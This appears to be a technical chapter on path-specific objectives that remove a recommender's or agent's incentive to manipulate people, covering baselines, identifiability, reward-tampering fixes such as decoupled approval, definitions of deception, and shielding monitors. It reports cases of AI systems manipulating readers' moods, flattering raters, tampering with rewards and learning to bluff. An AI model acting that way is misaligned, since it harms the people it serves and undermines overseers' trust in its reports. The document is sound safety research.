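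This method holds the whole mediator at its default value, which is too crude if some paths through the mediator are wanted. In the booking example, the customer's belief can come from the airline's confirmation or from the agent's message, and the designer wants to give credit only for the confirmation. Pearl's more general definition selects arrows instead of variables. Let g be the set of permitted arrows. Every variable V is a function of its parents, the variables with arrows into it, and of background factors u. In a modified model, this function becomes

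V = f_V(pa(g), pa*(not g), u).

The modified model computes a variable V from the new values of the parents that have a permitted arrow into V, and from the values the other parents would have had under the default action. The *path-specific effect* of an action is the difference between its outcome and the default outcome in this model.

Suppose the default in the booking example is to make no booking and send no message, and the designer blocks the arrow from message to belief. If an attempt succeeds nine times in ten and the airline's email always convinces the customer, attempting the booking scores 0.9 and not attempting it scores 0, whatever the agent writes. The agent now has a reason to make the booking but still has no reason to be honest, because neither a false message nor a useful one about check-in times changes its score.

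Pearl's definition also avoids the problem with the coin. The background factors u, which include the coin toss, are the same for the new action and for the default. An agent that sees the coin can therefore work out whether the button would be pressed under the default action. Similarly, a recommender can take into account that a reader has just had bad news from a friend.

### Building the path-specific objective

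Farquhar and colleagues turn this effect into an objective for a system that acts repeatedly. The designer first splits the state at each time t into a delicate part Zₜ and a robust part Sₜ, for which a reward is easier to specify. For the recommender, Zₜ could be the reader's mood and Sₜ the record of clicks and saved articles. Either part may influence the other, and both may influence the reward.

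The designer then chooses a default action ā for the decision being scored and a policy π for all later decisions. Normally π is the policy the system currently expects to follow. Fixing π leaves a single decision, as the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive requires.

From the present step onwards, the designer deletes the arrows from each action Aₜ to Zₜ₊₁ and from each robust state Sₜ to Zₜ₊₁. The arrows from Sₜ must be deleted too because an action can affect the person indirectly. For example, a recommender might add alarming articles to a saved list, and the list might upset the reader the next morning. The arrows from the delicate state remain, so the reader's mood can still affect later moods and clicks.

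The designer can now score a candidate action a by calculating the return with the default course of the delicate state put in:

score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z(ā))].

Here U is the total reward, and Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would take if the system chose ā now and followed π afterwards. Strictly, the path-specific objective is this score minus the return under the default action, but subtracting that return does not affect the choice because it is the same for every candidate.

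Suppose that matching is the default in the reader example and that the recommender will match in both later rounds. Provoking now scores 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1 and matching scores 1.5, so the recommender matches, giving up the 0.2 extra clicks that provoking would actually have earned. In the second round, if the reader is still settled, matching wins again by 1.0 to 0.6. If a friend's bad news has agitated the reader by then, the reader stays agitated under the default. The recommender gets full credit for the 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 clicks from matching, because it did not need to change the reader to get them.

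The recommender can't use the real clicks as its reward, since they include the effect of any change in the user's mood. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The model has to predict what the original user would click on, so its training data must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions. One option is to train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system showed that post alone. More generally, the default course can come from a hypothetical policy, an assumed trend or the person's present state.

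### Why no control incentive remains

In their proposition, Farquhar and colleagues state that, for any decision in a problem of this kind, the graph with the arrows deleted admits no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. They also state that the path-specific objective equals, up to a constant, the return from taking action a and then following policy π while the delicate state takes its default course.

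The first part follows from the graphical test, which checks for directed paths from the decision through Z to the score. Every such path must enter the delicate state through an arrow from an action or from the robust state. The designer has deleted both kinds of arrow, so the modified graph has no directed path from an action to Z.

For the second part, Pearl's replacement rule means that any function that takes the delicate state Z as an input receives the value Z would have had under ā, since the action no longer affects Z. All other inputs respond to the new action as usual. The return in this modified model is therefore the ordinary return with Z(ā) in place of the actual delicate state.

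Together, the two parts explain why the result applies to a system acting in the real world, where the deleted arrows still exist. A policy optimal for the path-specific objective in the real world is also optimal for the ordinary return in the modified model, so the modified graph is the right one for working out the system's incentives. That graph contains no incentive to control the person's delicate state.

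The proof assumes that the designer has drawn the graph correctly and that nothing the present action affects can influence the default course. If a company estimated the reader's default mood from a survey taken a week after the recommendation, the recommendation could change the reader's answers, and therefore the estimate and the score. This would restore a path through the person, even though the designer had deleted the obvious arrows.

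### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short way. The agent can go the long way, try the short way, or barge the person into the river. The delicate state is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, then the episode ends | Reward 1, then the episode ends |
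| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person lands in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, which gives a return of 10. A penalty of 11 for barging would lower the return to −1 and make the long way better. Farquhar and colleagues use this penalised return only to check the result, because the method is meant for cases where designers don't know what penalty to write.

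The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person stayed where they are. In that calculation, the short way earns nothing while the person is on the path, even if the agent barges. The agent therefore takes the long way and gets a return of 1, with or without the penalty.

Another agent tested has a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. The person's current position is then the river, so the short way scores 10 and the agent deliberately takes it. Its average return is 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for accidental barging. An agent that ignored the change and still went the long way would incur the same penalties without getting the larger reward.

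Farquhar and colleagues consider this adaptation desirable in many cases. It seems reasonable if the person has jumped into the river for a swim, but less so if the agent has just pushed them in. The objective also gives the agent no reason to help, because it would get no reward for pulling the person out before going for the ice cream.

A recommender would behave the same way after an exploratory choice agitated a reader. It would treat the agitation as part of the reader's present state and benefit from the extra clicks. Reinforcement learning relies on exploration, so such accidents will happen during training. A designer who doesn't want the system to benefit from them needs an additional rule.

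### Leaving a state alone or keeping it constant

A common alternative is to penalise the system for changing the person. Ward and colleagues say that such impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". A penalty on changes in the person's preferences makes those preferences part of the score, so the system still has an instrumental control incentive over them and may try to prevent the person from developing new interests.

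Suppose that an exploratory choice has agitated the reader before the second round. The recommender can offer a matching article, or a soothing one that gets 0.3 clicks and leaves the reader settled in the third round. Its objective subtracts one click for every round in which the reader's mood differs from what it would have been if the recommender had always offered matching articles. Matching twice scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 = −0.4, while soothing and then matching scores 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.2, so the penalised recommender soothes the reader.

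The path-specific recommender takes the agitated mood as its new default, so matching twice scores 1.6. Soothing first scores only 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, because the recommender gets no credit for the change in mood. The recommender therefore leaves the reader agitated.

Most people would prefer the penalised recommender in this case. But suppose the change was a new interest in opera and all the numbers were the same. The penalised recommender would then offer articles that put the reader off opera, while the path-specific one would offer articles for someone who likes it. Neither objective accounts for whether the change was good for the reader. The path-specific objective is better suited to people who change for their own reasons, but it will not undo harm that has already happened.

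### In what sense the influence is unintended

Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting agent does not intend to use the delicate state. They rely on the account of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, you intend an effect if you would have had no reason to act as you did had the effect been guaranteed anyway.

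Their formal definition compares an action a with a reference set of alternatives. Let O be a set of variables and O(a) the values they take under a. The agent intends to affect O if some alternative a′ satisfies

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, O = O(a))],

and no smaller set meets this condition. The agent also intends to affect each variable in such a set. The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons for one action. In one of their examples, a man plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and he would still have planted it if either death had been certain.

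The account can distinguish between two recommenders that behave identically. Suppose the provoking article is popular and gets 0.6 clicks in the first round. An ordinary recommender offers it and expects 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.2 clicks. If the agitated mood were guaranteed, matching would earn 2.1, slightly less than the provoking article. If the first-round result of 0.6 were guaranteed as well, matching would also earn 2.2. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so the recommender intends both to get the first click and to agitate the reader.

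A path-specific recommender also offers the article, because 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.6 is more than 1.5. The reader's actual mood does not affect its score, so guaranteeing that mood would change nothing. Guaranteeing the first-round result alone would make matching equally good, so the recommender intends only the click. The reader ends up just as agitated, but as a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* refines Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention so that it identifies particular outcomes. It proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from the agent's decision through the outcome variable to its score. The path-specific objective removes every such path through the delicate state, so an agent with this objective cannot intentionally influence that state in the refined sense either.

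Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness without regard to intention. Their measure is how much more likely an action makes a bad outcome than an alternative would have, with an allowance for what the alternative would give up. In the reader example, the provoking article makes agitation certain, while the alternative would have avoided it but received 0.1 fewer clicks in the first round. By this measure, the path-specific recommender's choice could be highly blameworthy even though the recommender did not intend the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the probabilities need not be the agent's own, since a doctor who hasn't read a drug's warnings should not be judged by his mistaken confidence.

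The law also recognises *indirect intent*, which can cover side effects that someone was almost certain to cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of a person who bombs a plane for the insurance money and so indirectly intends murder. The paper's definition covers only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. A company therefore can't use the proof to show that its recommender lacks intent in every legal sense.

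The result also depends on which variables the designer chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model combines them into one variable, that person intends the death.

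A designer could make the same distinction by accident when describing a reader. Suppose frightening headlines make readers more alert, and alertness increases clicks but causes distress. If the designer treats only distress as delicate, deleting the arrows into distress has no effect on the score, because the clicks come from alertness. The recommender will continue to frighten its readers, and their distress will count as unintended under the formal account.

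Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the alternatives considered. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay that would please his parents instead. Similarly, a recommender that shows its reader a provoking article may not count as intending the agitation if its only alternative is another provoking article.

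Finally, the proof applies to an optimal policy, and a trained system may have learned a different one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes testing whether a system intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. In one example, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to seek emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin. The change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

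The test can mislead if the added information also changes how the system interprets the request. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but the model more likely refused because the word "C-4" made it recognise what the text was about. With a simulated reader, a tester can avoid this problem by fixing the mood inside the simulation without changing anything the recommender observes.

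## Choosing and estimating the baseline for the person's state

A path-specific objective scores an action as if the person's state had followed a *baseline*, an assumed course for that state that does not depend on the action. In the three-round example, the baseline was easy to state because the reader would have stayed settled. On a real site, nobody knows how a reader's mood or interests would have developed, so the designer has to choose a baseline and then estimate it.

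### Three kinds of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues describe three options. Let sₜ be the present robust state, zₜ the present delicate state, and z̄ the delicate state that the objective assumes n steps later.

| Baseline | How the objective sets z̄ | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | The state that would follow from sₜ and zₜ if a trusted policy π̄ made the choices | A simulator of how people respond to the system |
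| Assumed rule | The state that a rule p̂ predicts from sₜ and zₜ | Knowledge of how the state tends to change by itself |
| Fixed state | z̄ = zₜ | A measurement of the present state |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled option and treat the other two as heuristics. It is also the most demanding, and it can mislead because a trusted policy influences people too. A news site has to show its readers something, so its trusted policy might be to pick articles at random. If random articles would get a reader interested in politics and a feed of only sports articles would not, the reader's "natural" course depends on which policy the designer trusts, so the designer's choice also sets how much influence is treated as normal.

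If a designer assumes a rule for how a person's state changes, they don't have to simulate the whole system. They could estimate the rule by surveying the same people every few months. But if those people already use a similar recommender, the rule will include that recommender's influence. If it has made them more partisan, the new system will choose articles as if its readers grow more partisan every month, including readers who would not have done so.

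A fixed state is the simplest baseline to use, and it works if people change little while the system is in use. When people change for their own reasons, a fixed baseline wrongly attributes those changes to the system.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in a simulation of content recommendation built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The trusted policy recommended articles at random, the assumed rule slightly increased each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step, and the fixed baseline used users' initial preferences. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, the trusted policy by slightly more than the others, and none added more than 15 per cent to the training time. The similarity is weak evidence about real people, though, because the simulated users' preferences change only through what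 the recommender shows them. The simulation therefore leaves out changes with other causes, which a fixed baseline misses.

### A reader who becomes interested in politics

Suppose a reader clicks on a sport article with probability 0.5 in every round. The reader's interest in politics grows without the recommender's help, so the probability of clicking on a political article rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then 0.8. The recommender picks whichever article its baseline favours.

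| Baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in round 1 | Sport, 0.5 | Sport, 0.5 | Sport, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Natural drift | Sport, 0.5 | Politics, 0.6 | Politics, 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Frozen again each round | Sport, 0.5 | Politics, 0.6 | Politics, 0.8 | 1.9 |

The model frozen in round one still uses a probability of 0.3 for politics, so it never offers the articles the reader now prefers. Freezing the state again each round fixes this without a forecast, because the recommender only has to detect that the reader has changed.

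However, re-freezing carries forward any change the system has caused. Suppose a second reader's probability for politics would have stayed at 0.3, but an exploratory political article in round one happens to raise it to 0.7 from then on. The re-frozen baseline treats 0.7 as the reader's own taste, so the recommender offers politics in both later rounds. If those articles raise the reader's interest further, the next baseline includes that increase too. The change can therefore build up even though the recommender never had an incentive to cause it.

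When a baseline starts is therefore a separate choice from the rule it follows. All three of Farquhar and colleagues' formulas start from the present state, so even a perfect forecast under a trusted policy would include the second reader's new interest. Starting every forecast from round one would leave that interest out, but it can also lead to worse recommendations. Suppose one bad political article puts the first reader off politics, so that the probability of a click on a political article falls to 0.1. A baseline that starts from round one still uses 0.6 and 0.8, so the recommender offers two political articles. The expected total is 0.2 clicks, compared with 1.0 for two sport articles.

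### Keeping the baseline independent of the action

Farquhar and colleagues require a baseline that does not depend on anything the scored action affects. If the objective used the state that actually follows each action, it would be the ordinary objective, and the recommender in the original three-round example would provoke its reader. Estimating the baseline by surveying readers after they have seen the article could have the same result.

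A baseline estimated from other people can still depend on the system's actions, though the dependence is harder to see. A company might estimate the baseline from a control group that does not use the recommender. But readers forward articles to their friends, some of whom will be in the control group. An article that agitates a reader can then agitate those friends too, which shifts the baseline used for that reader.

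The baseline should also not depend on the system's current policy, because if it does, the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply. Suppose readers tire of whatever they have seen all month. They click on politics with probability 0.6 after a month of sport and 0.4 after a month of politics, and on sport with probability 0.5 in both cases. If the company re-estimates the baseline every month from its own readers, the recommender will alternate between politics and sport indefinitely, even though no single recommendation gains anything by changing a reader.

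### What an experiment can show about one round

When an action affects only the present round, the designer can estimate its score from an experiment. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, give a formula for this case. Let x be the option being scored, x₀ the default option and z the mediator, such as the reader's mood. The score is

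θ(x) = Σ_z Pₓ(click given z) × Pₓ₀(z).

The designer takes the click rates for each mood from people who received x, but weights them by how common each mood was among people who received x₀.

Suppose a site shows some readers a plain headline and others an alarming one, and can measure their moods before they decide whether to click.

| | Plain headline | Alarming headline |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who are calm afterwards | 80% | 30% |
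| Click probability if calm | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Click probability if agitated | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The plain headline gets 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 clicks per reader, and the alarming one gets 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65. With the plain headline as the default, the alarming headline scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. The alarming headline's whole advantage came from agitating people, so a path-specific recommender would choose the plain one.

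The formula assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the mood and the click. The assumption would be false if tired readers were more easily agitated and also clicked more on everything. The readers who stayed calm after an alarming headline would then be mostly rested people, who click less, and 0.3 would be too low an estimate for the others. Assigning headlines to readers at random does not solve this, because it does not make their moods random. Shrivastava and colleagues note that data alone cannot test the assumption.

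The calculation needs more data when it relies on moods that an option rarely produces. If an alarming headline left only 1 per cent of its readers calm, a trial of 1,000 readers would include about ten calm ones, and their clicks would supply 80 per cent of the weight in the estimate. The more strongly an option influences people, the harder it is to estimate how well it would do without that influence.

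### Why experiments fail over several rounds

Over several rounds, even unlimited experiments are generally not enough. The reason lies in the shape of the graph, as Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Suppose that readers can save an article to a list, which they see again the next morning. The saved list reminds them to click, which the designer wants to count, and it can also upset them, which the designer wants to ignore:

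article → saved list → later click (counted)

article → saved list → mood → later click (not counted)

To score an article, the designer needs the list that the article would produce for the first path and the list that the default article would have produced for the second, both for the same reader on the same day. Avin and colleagues call a variable like this list a *recanting witness*, because the calculation uses one value for it on one path and a different value on another. Experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if the graph contains a recanting witness, but they can if it contains none and no hidden factor affects two of the variables at once.

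Their proof constructs two worlds in which every possible experiment would give the same results but the effect differs. The same construction can be made with three equally common types of reader, who differ in which articles they would save.

| Type of reader | World 1: default article | World 1: new article | World 2: default article | World 2: new article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Not saved | Saved | Saved | Saved |
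| Second | Saved | Not saved | Saved | Not saved |
| Third | Saved | Not saved | Not saved | Not saved |

In both worlds, two thirds of readers save the default article and one third save the new one. Suppose that a saved article always upsets its reader, and that readers who have a saved article or are upset always click later, while other readers click half the time. Then in both worlds, the default article leads to a click with probability 5/6 and the new one with probability 2/3.

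The new article can also be scored with each reader in the mood the default article would have left them in. In World 1, every reader would save exactly one of the two articles. Each reader therefore either has the new article on their list or is upset because of the default one, so everyone clicks and the score is 1. In World 2, the third type saves neither article and clicks half the time, so the score is 5/6. The new article therefore beats the default in World 1 but only equals it in World 2. A site cannot learn from trials which world it is in, because no trial can show the same reader both articles for the first time.

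*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) states the condition for graphs without hidden common causes as a rule that a path that counts must not begin with the same arrow as one that doesn't. The saved list breaks this rule, but the headline experiment satisfies it because one path goes straight from the headline to the click and the other goes first to the mood.

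Most recommenders break it even if they have no saved lists. A click enters the reader's record, the record affects the next recommendation, and that recommendation affects both the next click and the reader's mood. The only way to avoid this is to stop the system from adapting to what its users do, but recommenders are usually built to adapt.

Avin and colleagues mention linear models as one exception. In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so the effect along a path is the same for everybody and the designer does not need to know how two outcomes are related in one person. Such a model could not represent a mood that makes people click only when an article is also relevant to them. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids comparing two versions of the same person by defining mediation in terms of randomised trials that someone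 could run in future. Its answers match those of the older theory except where there is a recanting witness, so it does not recover the quantity that the recommender's designer wanted.

### What simulations and bounds add

In a simulation, the programmer can show a simulated reader the default article, reset everything including the random numbers, and then show the same reader the new article. With both saved lists, the programmer can calculate the score exactly. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compute the objective in simulation. But the rules written for the simulated readers already determine whether those readers live in World 1 or World 2. Even if the designer tuned the simulator to match real trials, either set of rules would have fitted equally well.

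Farquhar and colleagues add that milder assumptions could sometimes give bounds. In the example, the trials show that two thirds of readers save the default article and one third save the new one. The share who would save neither must then be between zero and one third, so the new article's score is between 5/6 and 1. The default article scores 5/6, so the designer can conclude that the new article is at least as good without knowing which world is real. In other cases the range will extend both above and below the default's score, and the designer will need a further assumption or a different kind of evidence.

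With a poor estimate of the baseline, the system will choose articles for a reader who differs from the real one, and may serve the real one badly. But it still gains nothing by steering the real reader, provided that the estimate does not depend on the system's action. For a designer who cares more about preventing manipulation than about getting clicks, this is the main argument for using a rough baseline.

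### Inferring a person's state from behaviour

All of these calculations use the person's state as if the designer could measure it, but the designer usually has only clicks, ratings and messages. Kasirzadeh and Evans's two students, Alice and Bob, had identical records although only Alice cared about politics. Suppose half of the readers with that record would click on a federal politics article with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A model that uses only the records will give all of them a baseline of 0.5, which is the correct average but is off by 0.3 for each reader.

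Asking people would help, although their answers may reflect the system's influence. A company could survey a sample of users before they start using the system and use the results only to compute the training score. Farquhar and colleagues note that if the system cannot observe part of the person's state but the designer can, the designer can still calculate the objective.

Another option is to infer preferences from choices, which requires a model of how preferences produce behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system cannot learn this model from its own data, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. A common assumption is that people choose in line with their goals, with some random error. That assumption does not cover people the system has misled. If a recommender has worn a reader down until they click on anything, a system that relies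 on it will infer that the reader likes everything.

The Causal Incentives Working Group's post cites work by Carroll and others that used a recommender's interactions with users over several steps in a toy environment to infer how it affects their preferences. The group lists inferring sufficiently accurate causal models as work still to do.

### Earlier methods as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing a baseline, though most of them concerned agents that tamper with their reward function. In those cases, the delicate state is whatever produces the reward, which can include the user who gives the ratings.

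**Decoupled approval** separates the action that a user rates from the action that the system takes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the user to rate the other, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely.

Suppose an assistant can help, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter, which deserves 0 but raises every rating the user gives in that round by 3. With ordinary training, helping earns 1 and flattery earns 3, so the assistant learns to flatter. Under decoupled approval, if the assistant carries out each action half the time regardless of which proposal is rated, proposals to help earn (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 on average and proposals to flatter earn (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. Flattery raises both averages by 1.5, so the gap between them remains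 the 1 point that the proposals deserve.

The baseline here is the mood that another draw from the same policy would produce, so it depends on the current policy. Uesato and colleagues prove that this dependence does not distort the average direction of training if tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. In their experiments in a 3D environment, ordinary agents tampered but decoupled ones did not. With real users, tampering may not shift all ratings equally. If flattery raised only the ratings of further flattery, proposals to flatter would still earn 1.5 but proposals to help would earn 1, so the assistant would learn to flatter. The theory also assumes that users can judge an action's long-term consequences when they rate it.

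With **counterfactual reward functions**, the agent predicts which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed safe policy, and then maximises that function. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have set the rewards correctly, so it collects diamonds. It may still have a reason to gather information about what the safe policy would have led to. Everitt and colleagues say this is often desirable but could go wrong, for example if the agent forcefully interrogated the user.

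**Uninfluenceable learning** is a more general requirement. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines a learning process as uninfluenceable if background facts about the environment determine it entirely, so that the agent's actions cannot change which reward function it learns. In the paper's simulation, an agent can ask either of two parents what to do, and the mother's answer is the correct one. The standard agent asks the father, who is closer, while an agent that uses a counterfactual version of the learning process asks the mother.

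The paper also defines a weaker property, *unriggability*, which restricts how the process updates but still allows manipulation. Suppose half of an airline's customers want window seats and half want aisle seats, and a confusing question makes every customer give the opposite answer. The average answer does not change, but the system learns the wrong preference for every customer. According to the paper, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want either guarantee must decide a lot in advance. This is a serious drawback if users are expected to change their minds.

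**Frozen preference models**, which *Agent Incentives* proposed for recommenders, are fixed-state baselines, and they would have kept offering sport to the first reader. Current-reward-function optimisation, in which an agent judges future events by its present reward function, also fixes the state but does so again at each step. Like the agent that avoided the user in the grid, a recommender of this kind may protect its present standard if it plans for later changes to that standard. In round one, the recommender values a political article at 0.3 in every round. If it foresees that it will offer politics in rounds two and three, it expects 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 clicks by its present standard. If it could stop the reader from becoming interested in politics, it would keep offering sport and expect 1.5, so it would have a reason to prevent that interest from developing. An agent that ignores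 such changes avoids this problem. So does Farquhar and colleagues' objective, because its predictions of later choices depend on the assumed state, not the real one.

Two other proposals fit the scheme less well. Taylor's method takes its baseline from the agent's own usual behaviour. Context swapping, from Krueger and colleagues, resembles a trusted policy.

### When the state is a belief

A belief differs from a preference in that it can be true or false, which gives the designer another way to judge influence. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use structural causal games, which are causal models with several agents, and define deception without looking inside any of the agents. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

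- S intends to bring about T's decision.
- T believes the proposition, and it is false.
- S does not believe it.

T *believes* a proposition if T acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. Suppose a customer cancels his other travel plans after the agent reports a booking. He believes the booking was made if he would have kept those plans had he known it had failed. The third condition excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire's sincere but wrong call. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions, and that an all-or-nothing notion of belief is less precise than a continuous one. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) instead propose a graded measure, which they turn into a reward term for agents that communicate.

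Ward, Toni and Belardinelli illustrate their definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If the target attacks only when the signaller retreats, a signaller that always defends, bluffing when weak, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. This is slightly more than the 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points it would average by honestly retreating when weak.

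Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on this game. With no safeguard, the signaller learned to bluff. They then gave the signaller a path-specific objective by removing the arrow from its decision to the target's during training. The target's decision followed a baseline whatever the signaller did, so the signaller gained only from the action that suited its type. It learned the honest policy as a result.

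They compared this with *shielding*, in which a monitor rejects unsafe policies. Training starts from a policy known to be honest and moves to a better-scoring one only if a check of every possible situation finds no deception. Shielding also produced the honest policy. The two methods differed in a second game, where the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and the target must bet on it. The signaller usually gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet.

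| Method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Learned nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

In the betting game, the signaller can score only by influencing the target. Once the target's bet follows a baseline, every message gets the same score, so the signaller has nothing to learn. For the same reason, the booking agent had no incentive to write an honest report.

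Sahbane and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Both games last one step, the target's policy is fixed, and the best policies are simple enough to work out by hand. Checking every situation could be intractable in a larger problem, and shielding needs an honest policy to start from.

A language model's answer may also look deceptive even when it doesn't depend on what the listener believes. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open models on a guessing game and a stock-trading task, and found that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without the mechanism proposed to explain it. Other interventions, however, showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. If a model's false statements don't depend on the recipient, there is no reason to expect an objective that ignores the recipient's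 belief to reduce them.

A shield has an advantage over a baseline when somebody can check the facts, because it can let a booking agent report a real booking and stop it from inventing one. A shield does not help with states such as a reader's taste for politics, which is neither true nor false, so the designer still needs a baseline for those.

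## Why influence can remain after the incentive is removed

A path-specific objective doesn't reward a recommender for changing its reader, even if the baseline is rough. But the recommender can still change the reader while pursuing the clicks that are rewarded. Whether this does harm depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. A state is stable if behaviour that isn't aimed at influencing it is unlikely to harm it.

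A state can be stable and still easy to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Their software example is a site that makes users type a sentence before it deletes their files. This prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder, whereas a password guards against both. Path-specific objectives suit states that resist accidents but not deliberate attacks. If accidents can also harm the state, removing the incentive to manipulate it leaves some of the danger.

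### A popular article that agitates

The popular provoking article discussed earlier got 0.6 clicks in the first round, against 0.5 for a matching article, but a much smaller lead is enough for the recommender to show a provoking article. Suppose a new article agitates the reader in the same way, and a settled reader clicks on it with probability 0.52. Its path-specific score is 0.52 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.52, against 1.50 for a matching article, so the recommender shows it.

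The reader becomes agitated, and the site actually receives 0.52 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.12 clicks. The score leaves out the 0.6 clicks that come from the agitation, but leaving them out does not prevent the agitation.

The objective still offers some protection. An ordinary recommender would show an agitating article even if nobody clicked on it in the first round, because 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 is more than 1.5. The path-specific recommender shows one only if its first-round click probability is above 0.5, so it filters out agitating articles that are less popular than the matching one but not those that are more popular. The amount of protection depends on how often popular articles agitate people, which the causal diagram does not show.

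*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* uses the term *impact incentive* when a system will affect a variable, intentionally or not. The new article gives the recommender an impact incentive over the reader's mood without an instrumental control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, also radicalises them. A system that only looked for interesting content could then radicalise users as reliably as one that benefited from radicalising them.

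### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues observed this leftover influence when they tested their three baselines in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type, and a loyalty that determines how often its users visit. At each step, a small neural network chooses articles for ten visitors. Clicks raise loyalty, and showing someone a type of article raises their interest in it whether or not they click. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and each run lasted 2,000 steps.

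The incentive to change users comes from the way the simulation selects recommenders. Several run side by side, and every ten steps, copies of the most successful ones replace the least successful. A recommender does better when its users have become more predictable, so it is more likely to be copied even if its network never plans ahead. Krueger and colleagues found that adding this selection made users' interests change faster and further, though only among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60 per cent accuracy.

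Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust. They calculated the selection score using baseline interests instead of actual ones. They compared the three baselines with ordinary training, random recommendations and *context swapping*, a method from Krueger and colleagues that repeatedly moves each recommender to a different copy of the audience, so that any change it makes benefits another recommender.

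| Method | Change in users' interests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Substantial drift | Similar to the path-specific versions |
| Path-specific, all three baselines | Less drift by the end than with ordinary training | No meaningful loss |
| Context swapping | Less drift at first, more later | Slower to improve, then better |
| Random recommendations | Some drift | The recommender learns nothing |

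None of the methods appreciably changed how fast loyalty shifted. The researchers intended this, because they consider it legitimate to build loyalty through good service. But it leaves one of the original worries unaddressed. In Krueger and colleagues' runs, the audience usually came to consist of a single type of user after a few hundred steps, and an objective that protects only what users are interested in still lets a recommender gain from such changes.

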